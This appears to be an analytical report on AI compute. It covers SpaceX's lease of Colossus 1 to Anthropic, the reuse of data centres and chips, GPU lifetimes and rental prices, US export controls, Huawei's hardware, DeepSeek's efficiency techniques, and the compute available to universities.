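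On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take over all of the capacity at Colossus 1, more than 220,000 GPUs. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes a post in which Elon Musk wrote that he had been willing to lease the site because SpaceXAI "had already moved training to Colossus 2".

Bloomberg later reported a less flattering reason. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, which summarises the report, SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced Grok models across Colossus 1 and two other sites, but ran into delays connecting Colossus 1 to the others, which are more than 10 miles away. Colossus 1 also had an ageing network and several generations of Nvidia chips, while the newer sites' chips were more uniform.

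The two accounts can both be true, since Musk described where the training had gone and Bloomberg explained why Colossus 1 couldn't be part of it. Distance alone probably didn't cause the delays, because a signal covers 10 miles of fibre in less than a tenth of a millisecond. Old equipment or too little bandwidth would explain them better.

The mixed chips probably mattered less than many reports suggest. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* cites an estimate by the brokerage Mirae Asset of about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, and links this mix to a reported utilisation of only 11%. But the H200 is as fast as the H100 and differs mainly in its memory. If the GB200s had to slow down to the same pace, the cluster would perform like 220,000 H100s instead of 250,000, a loss of 12%. Leaving out the GB200s would reduce performance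 by 20%.

Each loss is far too small to explain a utilisation of 11%. It is unclear whether that figure describes one training job or the whole fleet, including idle chips. xAI had also trained Grok 4 on Colossus in 2025, at an estimated 29% of its 8-bit peak, so the site was able to train a frontier model.

Weak demand for Grok was probably the most important reason for the lease. If Grok had had enough users, SpaceX could have served them from Colossus 1, as Anthropic now serves its own customers, and the slow links and mixed chips would not have mattered much. *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) cites an analyst's estimate that Grok earned less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion. The Next Web reports that Grok downloads fell from 20 million in January to 8.3 million in April.

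SpaceX described the deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. The rent comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, more than the $2.5 billion operating loss SpaceX reported for its AI business in the first quarter of 2026.

Some Grok customers may have lost access to models because of the change. The night before the announcement, xAI gave users two weeks' notice that it would shut down several older Grok models. Willison wondered whether those models had been running at Colossus 1, which would fit the timing, but xAI hasn't confirmed it.

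### How long the lease lasts

Reports on the lease have given its length as anything from six months to three years. Some of them describe the longest possible term and others the shortest, and the companies have also changed the terms. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, traced the changes through both companies' filings. The first row of the table comes from Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026):

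| Date in 2026 | Who described it | Price | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | SpaceX, first public prospectus | $1.25 billion a month | To May 2029, with 90 days' notice |
| 28 May | Musk, on X | – | 180 days, then 90 days' notice |
| 12 June | SpaceX, final prospectus | $1.25 billion a month | To May 2029, with 90 days' notice after the first three months |
| 26 October | Anthropic, S-1 | About $3.1 billion a month from December | Into 2029, with 90 days' notice from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

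Musk's 180 days are probably the first three months plus the 90 days' notice, the shortest time the original agreement could last. Read literally, his post describes a minimum of 270 days. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* calculates that the longest term, three years, would bring in $45 billion and the shortest, six months, at most $7.5 billion.

The later agreements have the same kind of gap. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, but if both sides gave notice as early as they could, the agreements would end in early April and at the end of May 2027. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would then pay less than $19 billion from December onwards. The $84.5 billion total in 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) is out of date.

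The original $1.25 billion covered about 325,000 GPUs, some of them at Colossus 2, though many reports also treat it as the rent for Colossus 1 alone. If the 105,000 GPUs outside Colossus 1 were GB200s, the total was about 540,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic paid about $3.15 an hour for each. This is close to what an H100 rented for in September 2026, so SpaceX got roughly the market price for a cluster on which it had stopped training.

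In November, 金融界's *据悉Anthropic与SpaceX算力合同不延长 月租将上调至31亿美元* (2026) reported that Anthropic executives had told analysts the arrangement would not continue beyond the middle of 2027, which would mean leaving at almost the first opportunity. Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but that the opposite might happen, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). Later that month he said Anthropic could want another 10 GW (IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026)). Each side gains from appearing not to need the other, so these remarks are weak evidence of what either will do.

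Musk also said that SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg found it unclear whether the contract contains such a right. Once the notice period opens, SpaceX can end the agreements without giving a reason, so it would have little need for that right.

SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that it could easily reassign the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models if Anthropic left. This is believable during a shortage, and Google was already paying SpaceX $920 million a month for compute. But by the third quarter a single customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue. Replacing all of that revenue at the same price would be much harder if demand for AI had fallen.

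### Training at a site designed for inference

Using an inference site for training is harder than what Anthropic did at Colossus 1. For the 1.7-trillion-parameter model that suits 100,000 H100s, exchanging corrections over a training network takes 0.15 seconds per update, compared with 13 seconds for the arithmetic. If an inference site connected each chip at 10 gigabits per second, the exchange would take 5.4 seconds, and training would take up to 40% longer.

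A developer short of chips might accept that. A mixture-of-experts model would suffer much more if its experts didn't fit in one fast-linked group.

The owner can rebuild the network, use a low-communication training method such as DiLoCo, or leave the site as it is and generate attempts there for reinforcement learning while another site does the training. The last option needs no construction, so it is usually the first to consider.

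### Meta's recommendation chips and Prometheus

Meta had GPUs for its language models partly because it had bought more than it needed for another purpose. In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg recalled that the company had run short of GPUs in 2022, when it was trying to match TikTok's video recommendations. He decided to order twice as many as that work required, in case Meta later needed them for something unforeseen.

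A recommendation system looks up entries in enormous tables for each user, so it needs a lot of memory but does relatively little arithmetic. GPUs can run these systems and also train language models. Meta still had to connect its GPUs properly for training, and in early 2024 it described two new clusters of 24,576 H100 GPUs each. It could not have used its own MTIA chips to train language models, because it designed the first versions only to run recommendation models.

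Converting a building is a bigger job. Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio began as a conventional data centre in 2017, and Meta turned it towards AI in early 2025. Epoch AI expected at the time that its power would grow from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW by late 2026, according to GlobeSt. Even if Meta had reused all 319 MW, more than three quarters of the power would have been new, so Prometheus is better described as a large new site beside an old one.

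The existing site did give Meta a quick start. Epoch AI's timeline shows no AI capacity in September 2025, 92,000 H100-equivalents in October and about 410,000 in January 2026. Progress then slowed. In mid-2026, Epoch AI projected a million H100-equivalents by October, but its estimate at the end of November was 770,000, with 676 MW of IT power. With an overhead factor of 1.4, the whole facility would need about 950 MW, well below the planned 1,360 MW.

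Sometimes a building isn't worth keeping. SemiAnalysis reported that Meta demolished an unfinished data centre because its older design couldn't supply enough power to each rack.

### Lake Mariner's bitcoin mine

Lake Mariner, in New York State, is a bitcoin mine on the site of a former coal power station. Its owner, TeraWulf, now leases much of the site for AI. The cloud company Fluidstack runs AI chips there, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 as the users.

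The mining chips are useless for AI, since they can only repeat the one calculation that bitcoin requires. The mine's simple sheds and fans aren't suitable for liquid-cooled racks either, so TeraWulf has put up new buildings. It kept the large grid connection, which already worked. TeraWulf budgeted $8–10 million per megawatt for the work, excluding chips. Epoch AI generally assumes $12 million, so the saving is between a sixth and a third of the cost of the building and utility works, and a much smaller share of the total cost including chips.

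According to Epoch AI's timeline, the site had no AI computing capacity in October 2024, 20,000 H100-equivalents a year later and 72,000 at the end of March 2026. The timeline projected 270,000 by the end of October 2026 and 470,000 by March 2027. A bitcoin mine with a working grid connection can therefore have AI chips running in about a year, but filling the site takes much longer. Other miners have an incentive to convert their sites because they can earn far more per megawatt from AI customers than from bitcoin.

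### Training Apertus on the Alps supercomputer

Scientific supercomputers are often good for training language models, because large simulations also need thousands of chips that exchange results quickly. Alps, at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano, has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a CPU with a GPU about as fast as an H100. Researchers use it in fields including weather forecasting, climate science and physics, and its designers planned for AI from the start.

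A team from the supercomputing centre and two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, used up to 4,096 of the chips to train Apertus, an open language model released in September 2025. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula. The team put the chip time at about 6 million GPU-hours. That is roughly two months on 4,096 chips and implies a 16-bit utilisation of about 30%. At $2.40 per GPU-hour, renting the same chip time would have cost about $14 million.

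Training Apertus took about an eightieth of the compute estimated for Grok 4. At the same utilisation, the whole Alps supercomputer could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-4. But no other scientists could use the machine during those 100 days, and a public centre is unlikely to agree to that.

Supercomputers without GPUs are much less useful for training AI models. Japan's Fugaku, which uses only CPUs, was the fastest supercomputer in the world from 2020 to 2022. Researchers used 13,824 of its roughly 159,000 computers to train Fugaku-LLM, a 13-billion-parameter model, on about 380 billion tokens. The training took around 3 × 10²² FLOP, 200 times less than Apertus required.

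Using AI chips for science is also becoming harder. Many simulations need 64-bit numbers, which language models don't use. An H100 can do about 34 trillion ordinary 64-bit operations per second, but Nvidia cut this to little more than one trillion in the B300 to make room for the shorter number formats that AI developers want.

### Chips that can't switch

Chips designed only for inference usually lack something that training requires. Google's first TPU, in use from 2015, worked with 8-bit integers, which are too coarse for the tiny corrections that training makes to a model's parameters. Google added suitable number formats to the second version, and later TPUs have trained most of the company's large models.

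Memory can be just as strict a limit. The original chip from Groq, a maker of inference hardware, stores everything in 230 megabytes of very fast on-chip memory. At one byte per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model fills about 300 of these chips. Training needs about 18 bytes per parameter, so training the same model would take about 5,500 Groq chips, not counting the memory needed for intermediate results. Sixteen H100s could hold the same data.

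The start-up Taalas has built the parameters of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, into the circuits of its first chip. Such a chip can be extremely fast and cheap to run, but it becomes worthless when customers want a different model.

An inference chip that can load new parameters can still help with training by generating attempts for reinforcement learning. This work takes a growing share of compute, so a chip's inability to train models matters less than it used to. A fixed-model chip can't help in this way because its parameters never change.

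Tesla designed its Dojo training chip, the D1, to train the vision models in its cars on enormous amounts of video. Each D1 could do 362 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about a third as many as an H100, but it had only 440 megabytes of its own memory and needed Tesla's own software. Meanwhile, Tesla trained its models on a growing number of Nvidia GPUs.

In August 2025 Musk disbanded the Dojo team and called the second version "an evolutionary dead end". He wanted Tesla to concentrate on the chips it was developing for cars and robots, which could also do some training in data centres. In January 2026 he said Tesla would resume work on a third version. Tesla could have rented surplus Nvidia GPUs to almost any AI company, but few outside developers would have wanted to rewrite their software for Dojo. A company comparing a specialised chip with a GPU should take this lack of other customers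 into account.

### How long AI chips stay useful

Reuse is worth planning for only if the chips are still useful when their first job ends. Large cloud companies typically spread the cost of their AI servers over about six years. The investor Michael Burry claimed in 2025 that using such long periods overstates their profits, and other critics think three years would be more realistic. For an H100 that costs $45,000 including its share of the server, the annual expense is $7,500 over six years or $15,000 over three.

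The chips seem to last long enough. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) points out that cloud companies retired Nvidia's K80, V100 and P100 after about seven, eight and nine years, and never because the chips had stopped working. The 9% annual failure rate that some critics cite is based on interruptions during Meta's Llama 3 training run, and a restart fixes many of those.

Actual replacements are rarer. At an American university supercomputing centre, staff replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. These rates come from only six replaced cards, about two of them H100s, so the difference between the two chips means little. Neither rate suggests that wear will determine how long GPUs stay in service.

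Burry's argument is mainly economic, however. A working chip can still lose most of its value if newer ones do the same job much more cheaply. Rental prices are the best test of this, and in 2026 they went the other way. According to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, the H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on 7 September, 22% more than a month earlier and four years after its launch. The newer chips cost more:

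| Chip | Rent per hour | Compared with H100 | 8-bit speed compared with H100 | Memory speed compared with H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.28 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H200 | $4.56 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| B200 | $6.75 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

The H200 does no more arithmetic than the H100, but customers pay 40% more for it, which roughly matches its advantage in memory speed. This suggests that inference, which depends heavily on memory, strongly influences these prices. The H100 costs slightly more per unit of arithmetic than the B200, which shows how scarce the newer chips are.

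Prices vary with the source and the week. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that customers were paying $2.74 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Because the September price comes from a different index, the lower October figure doesn't prove rents had fallen. Planners should use prices from completed transactions where they can.

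Longer contracts are stronger evidence of demand for older chips. CoreWeave has rented out A100 chips, which date from 2020, on contracts that run into 2029. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* attributes the demand to limited power and older infrastructure. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, may also add to demand, because many are small enough to run on older chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* calculates that these models do a task for about a fifth of the cost of comparable closed ones. Ornn sells data on chip prices, so it benefits from an active rental market.

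Old chips nevertheless take up power that could earn more running newer ones. At September's rents, a megawatt of H100s at the density of Colossus 1 brings in about $21 million a year, and a megawatt of B200s at the density of Colossus 2 about $31 million, before running costs and if every chip is rented. New servers cost about $26 million per megawatt, so replacing the H100s would take more than two and a half years to pay for itself.

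If the owner puts the B200s into a new building instead, it spends $38 million per megawatt and gains the full $31 million a year, while still earning money from the H100s. Old chips are therefore likely to stay in use as long as companies can find new sites with power. If power became much scarcer than chips, owners would have reason to replace old chips sooner.

Most reuse will happen without moving the hardware. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that owners rarely move an installed rack, and that the loan agreements of CoreWeave and two similar companies restrict the sale of their GPU servers. A second user has to accept the location, cooling and network that the first one chose. CoreWeave's lenders assumed that its GPUs would lose all their value over six years, which is cautious compared with the A100 contracts.

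The evidence from 2026 suggests that six years is a reasonable estimate of a GPU's useful life and that three is too short. But all of these prices come from a year of severe shortage, so the six-year estimate won't be properly tested until new chips are plentiful. Zeoli notes that a GPU earns most of its revenue early in its life, so a company that expects equal revenue in all six years may still earn less than it planned.

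### A checklist for claims about reuse

1. **Power.** Find out how many megawatts the site can draw today, whether the figure includes cooling, and whether the utility can interrupt the supply.
2. **Cooling and floors.** Ask how much power and weight each rack position can take. If the building has no liquid cooling, add the cost and time of installing it or of using less dense racks.
3. **Chips.** Get the number of each model, since a total in H100-equivalents can hide chips with too little memory or the wrong number formats.
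4. **Network.** For a training claim, ask how many chips the training network joins and how fast the connection to each one is. For serving or reinforcement learning attempts, links within each server or rack may be enough.
5. **Software.** Check whether the new user has already run models of this size on the same kind of chip.
6. **New construction.** Separate what the owner keeps from what it adds. At Prometheus, most of the planned power was new.
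7. **Contract.** Use the earliest date on which either side can leave, and check whether lenders or existing customers have a say.
8. **Current work.** Ask where the present jobs will go. Chips that are already busy add nothing to total capacity when they change hands.

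## Developing models with scarce or restricted hardware

Developers that are short of good chips mostly build the same kinds of models as their competitors, but later and with more engineering effort. China is the main test case because the United States has restricted its access to advanced AI chips since 2022. University researchers, who have far fewer chips than Chinese companies, more often change what they study instead.

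### What US export controls allow in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of AI chips. It rates them by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

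BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms for direct sales to China in January. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a second rule, in force since 19 November, that also covers renting:

| Route | Terms |
|---|---|
| Newest Nvidia chips, sold to China | BIS normally refuses a licence |
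| Chips like the H200 (TPP under 21,000 and memory speed under 6,500 gigabytes per second), sold to China | BIS decides case by case; shipments to China may not exceed half of those to US customers |
| Chips for a Chinese company's own site abroad | BIS normally refuses a licence |
| Chips for a foreign data centre that rents to Chinese companies | Licence needed if they get more than 12 million TPP there |
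| Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed, except for buyers with US headquarters |

The November rule closes a gap in the licensing requirements. In May, guidance from BIS (2026) confirmed that Chinese companies needed licences for their own data centres abroad, but they could still rent the same chips from other providers. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. Providers that already rent out more than the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

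Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, they could deliver 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, about three quarters of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and less than a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. But the limit applies to each data centre, and sites count together only if a network lets them operate as one. A Chinese company could apparently rent 760 H100s at each of many unconnected sites, an arrangement that would be useless for a large pre-training run but fine for inference. This fits a prediction by SemiAnalysis, reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), that Chinese developers may train at home and serve users from abroad.

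The Chinese government restricts imports too, because it wants companies to depend less on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US government had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, and that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October before it stopped shipping them. Several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. That last figure is somewhat uncertain, because 600,000 H200s would cost well over $10 billion, too much for most of them to be part of the $2.4 billion. If it is right, those chips have about 40% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

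### Huawei's chips and the Horinger site

China has plenty of electricity and buildings for data centres but is short of AI chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of its data centres of all kinds at more than 24 GW, compared with 56 GW in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It estimates that Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power.

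The main limit on Huawei's chip output is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. Huawei has responded by designing a chip that doesn't use it, the Ascend 950PR, which makes up about half of its 2026 production and probably uses slower, more ordinary memory. Huawei intends this chip for processing prompts, a part of inference that needs a lot of arithmetic for each number read from memory. It saves its scarce fast memory for chips used to generate answers or train models.

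Huawei also makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips with fast links, compared with 72 in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack. If each Huawei chip has 0.76 times the speed of an H100, as Epoch AI assumes for the Ascend 910C, the system has about 1.6 times the computing capacity of the Nvidia rack.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of the largest Chinese sites, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated the power of its buildings from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images and excluded a zone with too little cooling for AI servers. They counted buildings as operating if coloured smears on the cooling fans showed that the fans were turning. They assumed that Huawei had filled these buildings with the kinds of chip it was selling four months earlier.

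The estimate for Horinger was about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 older 910B chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2, so Horinger's share is now about 5.5%. The 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so its share could be between 2% and 10%.

Huawei's Horinger site uses 170 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which works out to about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Colossus 2 has 1,180 per megawatt, so Horinger needs about 2.5 times as much electricity for the same computing capacity. Horinger reached its present size in August 2026. The largest site in the world two years earlier, Google's in Nebraska, was of similar size, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028.

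But 81,000 H100-equivalents is still a lot for training a single model. At only 25% utilisation, to allow for weaker software, Horinger could deliver 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, which is 50 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and about a third of the estimate for Grok 4.

### Z.ai's gigawatt site

*Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) describes a July report that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a 1 GW site using only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it. Z.ai is on a US trade blacklist, so it has more reason than most companies to avoid Nvidia.

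The gigawatt figure is probably a poor guide to the site's current computing capacity. At Horinger's ratio, using the full gigawatt would take about 340,000 H100-equivalents if the figure covers the whole facility, or 480,000 if it covers only IT equipment. That is 40–55% of what Huawei will make in 2026. Other Chinese manufacturers could supply some of the chips, but Huawei can't meet domestic demand and has therefore postponed selling AI chips abroad (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). According to the same report, Z.ai has several clusters of 10,000 chips. If the chips are similar to the 910C, each cluster has the capacity of about 7,600 H100s.

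Chinese companies also use smuggled chips. AIAIAI.FYI reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At Colossus 1's ratio of computing capacity to power, that would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's output for 2026. The 1.5 GW figure is second-hand, but if it is roughly right, counting only domestic chips greatly understates the computing capacity available to Chinese developers.

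### What DeepSeek did with restricted chips

DeepSeek, a developer funded by a Chinese hedge fund, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips. Nvidia made the H800 for China under an earlier version of the export rules. It did the arithmetic used in AI as fast as the H100, but its links to other chips in the same server carried 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. According to DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024, the training took 2.79 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour, excluding earlier research and experiments.

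Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.66 million GPU-hours. By the usual formula, each chip did about 340 trillion useful operations per second, an ordinary 35% of its 16-bit peak. Most of the reduction in computing time over a large dense model came from needing less arithmetic. DeepSeek's report and a 2025 paper on the model's hardware describe four techniques in detail.

The first reduces the memory used by attention. To avoid repeating work, a model stores some numbers about every earlier token in every layer. V3 stores a compressed list of 576 numbers, from which it reconstructs what it needs. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, each token takes

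576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes

Llama 3.1-405B needs about 516,000 bytes of memory for each token in a conversation. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 52 gigabytes of the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100, compared with 7 gigabytes for DeepSeek-V3.

DeepSeek's later models further reduce the computation and memory needed for long texts. In V3.2, released in 2025, a small component selects at most 2,048 earlier tokens to use in the main attention calculation for each new token. At 128,000 tokens, this cuts that calculation about 64-fold, although the small component still has to process every earlier token. For V4, released as a preview in April 2026, DeepSeek reports that at a million tokens the larger version needs about a tenth of V3.2's attention memory and about a quarter of its arithmetic per token.

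V3 also uses sparse experts, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for each token. The published download has 685 billion parameters because it includes an extra module for predicting several tokens at once. DeepSeek calculates that training takes 250 billion FLOP per token, about a tenth of what Llama 3.1-405B takes. To reduce traffic on the slow network between servers, the router sends each token to experts on at most four servers. The token crosses the network once per server, and faster links inside the server carry it to the right chips. The larger V4 model is sparser still, with 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion.

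DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers. One very large value can reduce the precision of all the numbers that share its scale, so DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale. It also regularly moved partial sums to circuits that add more precisely. In tests on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of its value with 16-bit numbers.

The last technique overlaps the exchange of tokens between experts with calculation. DeepSeek fed text into the chain of layers from both ends, so that each chip could calculate with one piece of text while data for another was in transit. To do this over restricted links, DeepSeek had to reserve 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip for moving data, which left about 15% of each chip unavailable for model arithmetic.

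### Whether scarcity caused the efficiency

Many commentators have concluded that export controls forced DeepSeek to become efficient. The history of the four techniques supports only a weaker claim:

| Technique | Earlier work without restricted chips | What DeepSeek added |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller attention memory | Google researchers published related methods in 2019 and 2023, and Meta used one in Llama 3 | Much stronger compression |
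| Sparse experts | Google trained a 600-billion-parameter model this way in 2020 | Smaller experts, limit of four servers per token |
| 8-bit training | Inflection, an American start-up, used it on 5,000 H100s in 2023 | Separate scales for small blocks, published in detail |
| Hidden communication | Google published a method for TPUs in 2023 | Two-way schedule, processing units reserved for data |

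Developers with plenty of chips want these savings too, because a model that needs half as much compute lets them serve twice as many users or train a larger successor. The server limit and the reserved processing units are most clearly responses to slow links. The H800's restrictions hardly explain 8-bit training, since the chip did arithmetic as fast as the H100, though a general shortage of chips may have made DeepSeek more eager to try it.

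DeepSeek's success is weak evidence that hardware shortages make developers more efficient, because dozens of Chinese developers faced the same export controls and DeepSeek became famous for doing unusually well. Its engineers and its owner's experience with fast trading software may explain more of its success than the shortage does. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies can use them on much larger clusters, and the efficiency does little to close the gap.

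It is harder to establish how far Chinese developers have learned to train on domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* describes V4 as optimised for Huawei's chips, but this does not mean that DeepSeek trained it on them. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found that only one notable developer, Z.ai, had disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips. It found no indication of the hardware used for at least 40% of the leading models it examined.

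Tech Buzz China also examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If the chips were as fast as the 910C and ran at 25% utilisation, they could train a model with 40 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens in about nine days, so they would have enough computing power. Keeping all 50,000 working together on immature software would be much harder.

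### Distillation and the gap between models

Distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, can replace a great deal of compute. DeepSeek showed this in January 2025 with a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, which it trained on 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its own much larger R1 model. The distilled model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, while a model of the same size trained directly with long reinforcement learning scored only 47.0%.

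Chinese developers may be getting similar help from American models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts, though DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000. If the exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be about 80 billion tokens, less than 1% of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training text. Distillation on this scale can't replace pre-training, but it can save a company much of the work of finding out how a model should reason, write code or use tools.

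The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model improved, because a model can learn a new skill from a few thousand good examples but may gain little from millions of routine ones. Chinese developers also do original research, so distillation explains at most part of their success.

Epoch AI found in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated China at parity with the G7 and its partners in models by August, though well behind in chips and cloud infrastructure. The best open Chinese models, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, still seem some months behind. The gap may be larger than it looks, because comparisons cover only released models and American companies may be holding back stronger ones.

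A gap of some months in models is much smaller than the two years by which Horinger trails the largest American sites. Foreign chips, distillation and a follower's lower research costs could each explain part of the difference. The first two depend on access that American companies or the US government can restrict.

### What universities and public programmes can train

Academic researchers work with far less than DeepSeek had. The table shows what some systems could train in 100 days, with the same assumptions as before (40% utilisation, 16-bit arithmetic and 20 tokens per parameter):

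| System | AI chips | FLOP in 100 days | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 8 H100s | 2.7 × 10²² | 15 billion |
| Princeton's 2024 cluster | 300 H100s | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 92 billion |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 GH200s | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 390 billion |
| JUPITER, Jülich | About 24,000 GH200s | 8.2 × 10²⁵ | 830 billion |

These limits assume that one project uses the whole machine, but a university cluster may have hundreds of users. A project that got a tenth of Princeton's cluster could train a model with about 29 billion parameters. JUPITER could in principle provide about four times GPT-4's training compute, but like Alps, it is shared with other scientists.

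Public programmes therefore have to choose between one large model and many small projects. The 6 million GPU-hours that went into the Swiss model Apertus could have given about 1,000 research groups an eight-GPU server for a month each. The American pilot for a National AI Research Resource has divided its computing time among hundreds of projects. This supports more people and ideas, but it can't produce a large open model that all of them could study.

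Much larger public machines may be coming. In October 2025, Nvidia and the US Department of Energy announced plans for Solstice, a system with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs at Argonne National Laboratory. Each GPU is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, so Solstice would have about three times Horinger's current computing capacity. Most academics would still get only a small share of it.

The shortage affects what academics study. Besiroglu and colleagues found in 2024 that purely academic teams had become less common in research that needs a lot of compute, especially on large language models. Many academics work on methods that need little hardware or use it more efficiently. FlashAttention, which a Stanford team published in 2022, rearranges the attention calculation so that a chip reads its memory less often, and most large developers now use it or something similar. Direct preference optimisation, also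 from Stanford, trains a model on human preferences without a separate scoring model or reinforcement learning, and Meta used it for Llama 3.

Other groups start from a model that a company has already trained. In the 2025 project s1, researchers from Stanford and elsewhere adapted a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model by training it on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning from one of Google's models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. But the project depended on expensive models from two companies. Without its own large training runs, a university can't easily find out how pre-training choices affect a frontier model, or whether a new method still works at a thousand times the scale.

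### Whether limits redirect research or slow it

The argument that limits on computing redirect research is strongest for hardware. Huawei designed a chip around the memory it could get and built systems that link more chips than Nvidia sells in a rack. Developers who use this equipment have to adapt their models and software to it. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that the shortage has also encouraged Chinese companies to develop compute-efficient open models and training methods for Chinese chips. Publishing a model's parameters makes particular sense for a company that can't serve many users itself, since others can then run the model on their own hardware.

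These changes could outlast the controls. A company that has rewritten its software for Ascend chips has less reason to return to Nvidia, and every customer gives Huawei more money and experience. Beijing seems to value this independence enough to accept a worse shortage now, since it has decided to hold back H200s.

Chinese developers have obtained American chips by renting them abroad and, in some cases, smuggling them. They would have had little reason to do this if a different line of research suited them as well. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. DeepSeek wrote in its V3.2 report that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it had been trained with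 less compute, and proposed using more to fix this.

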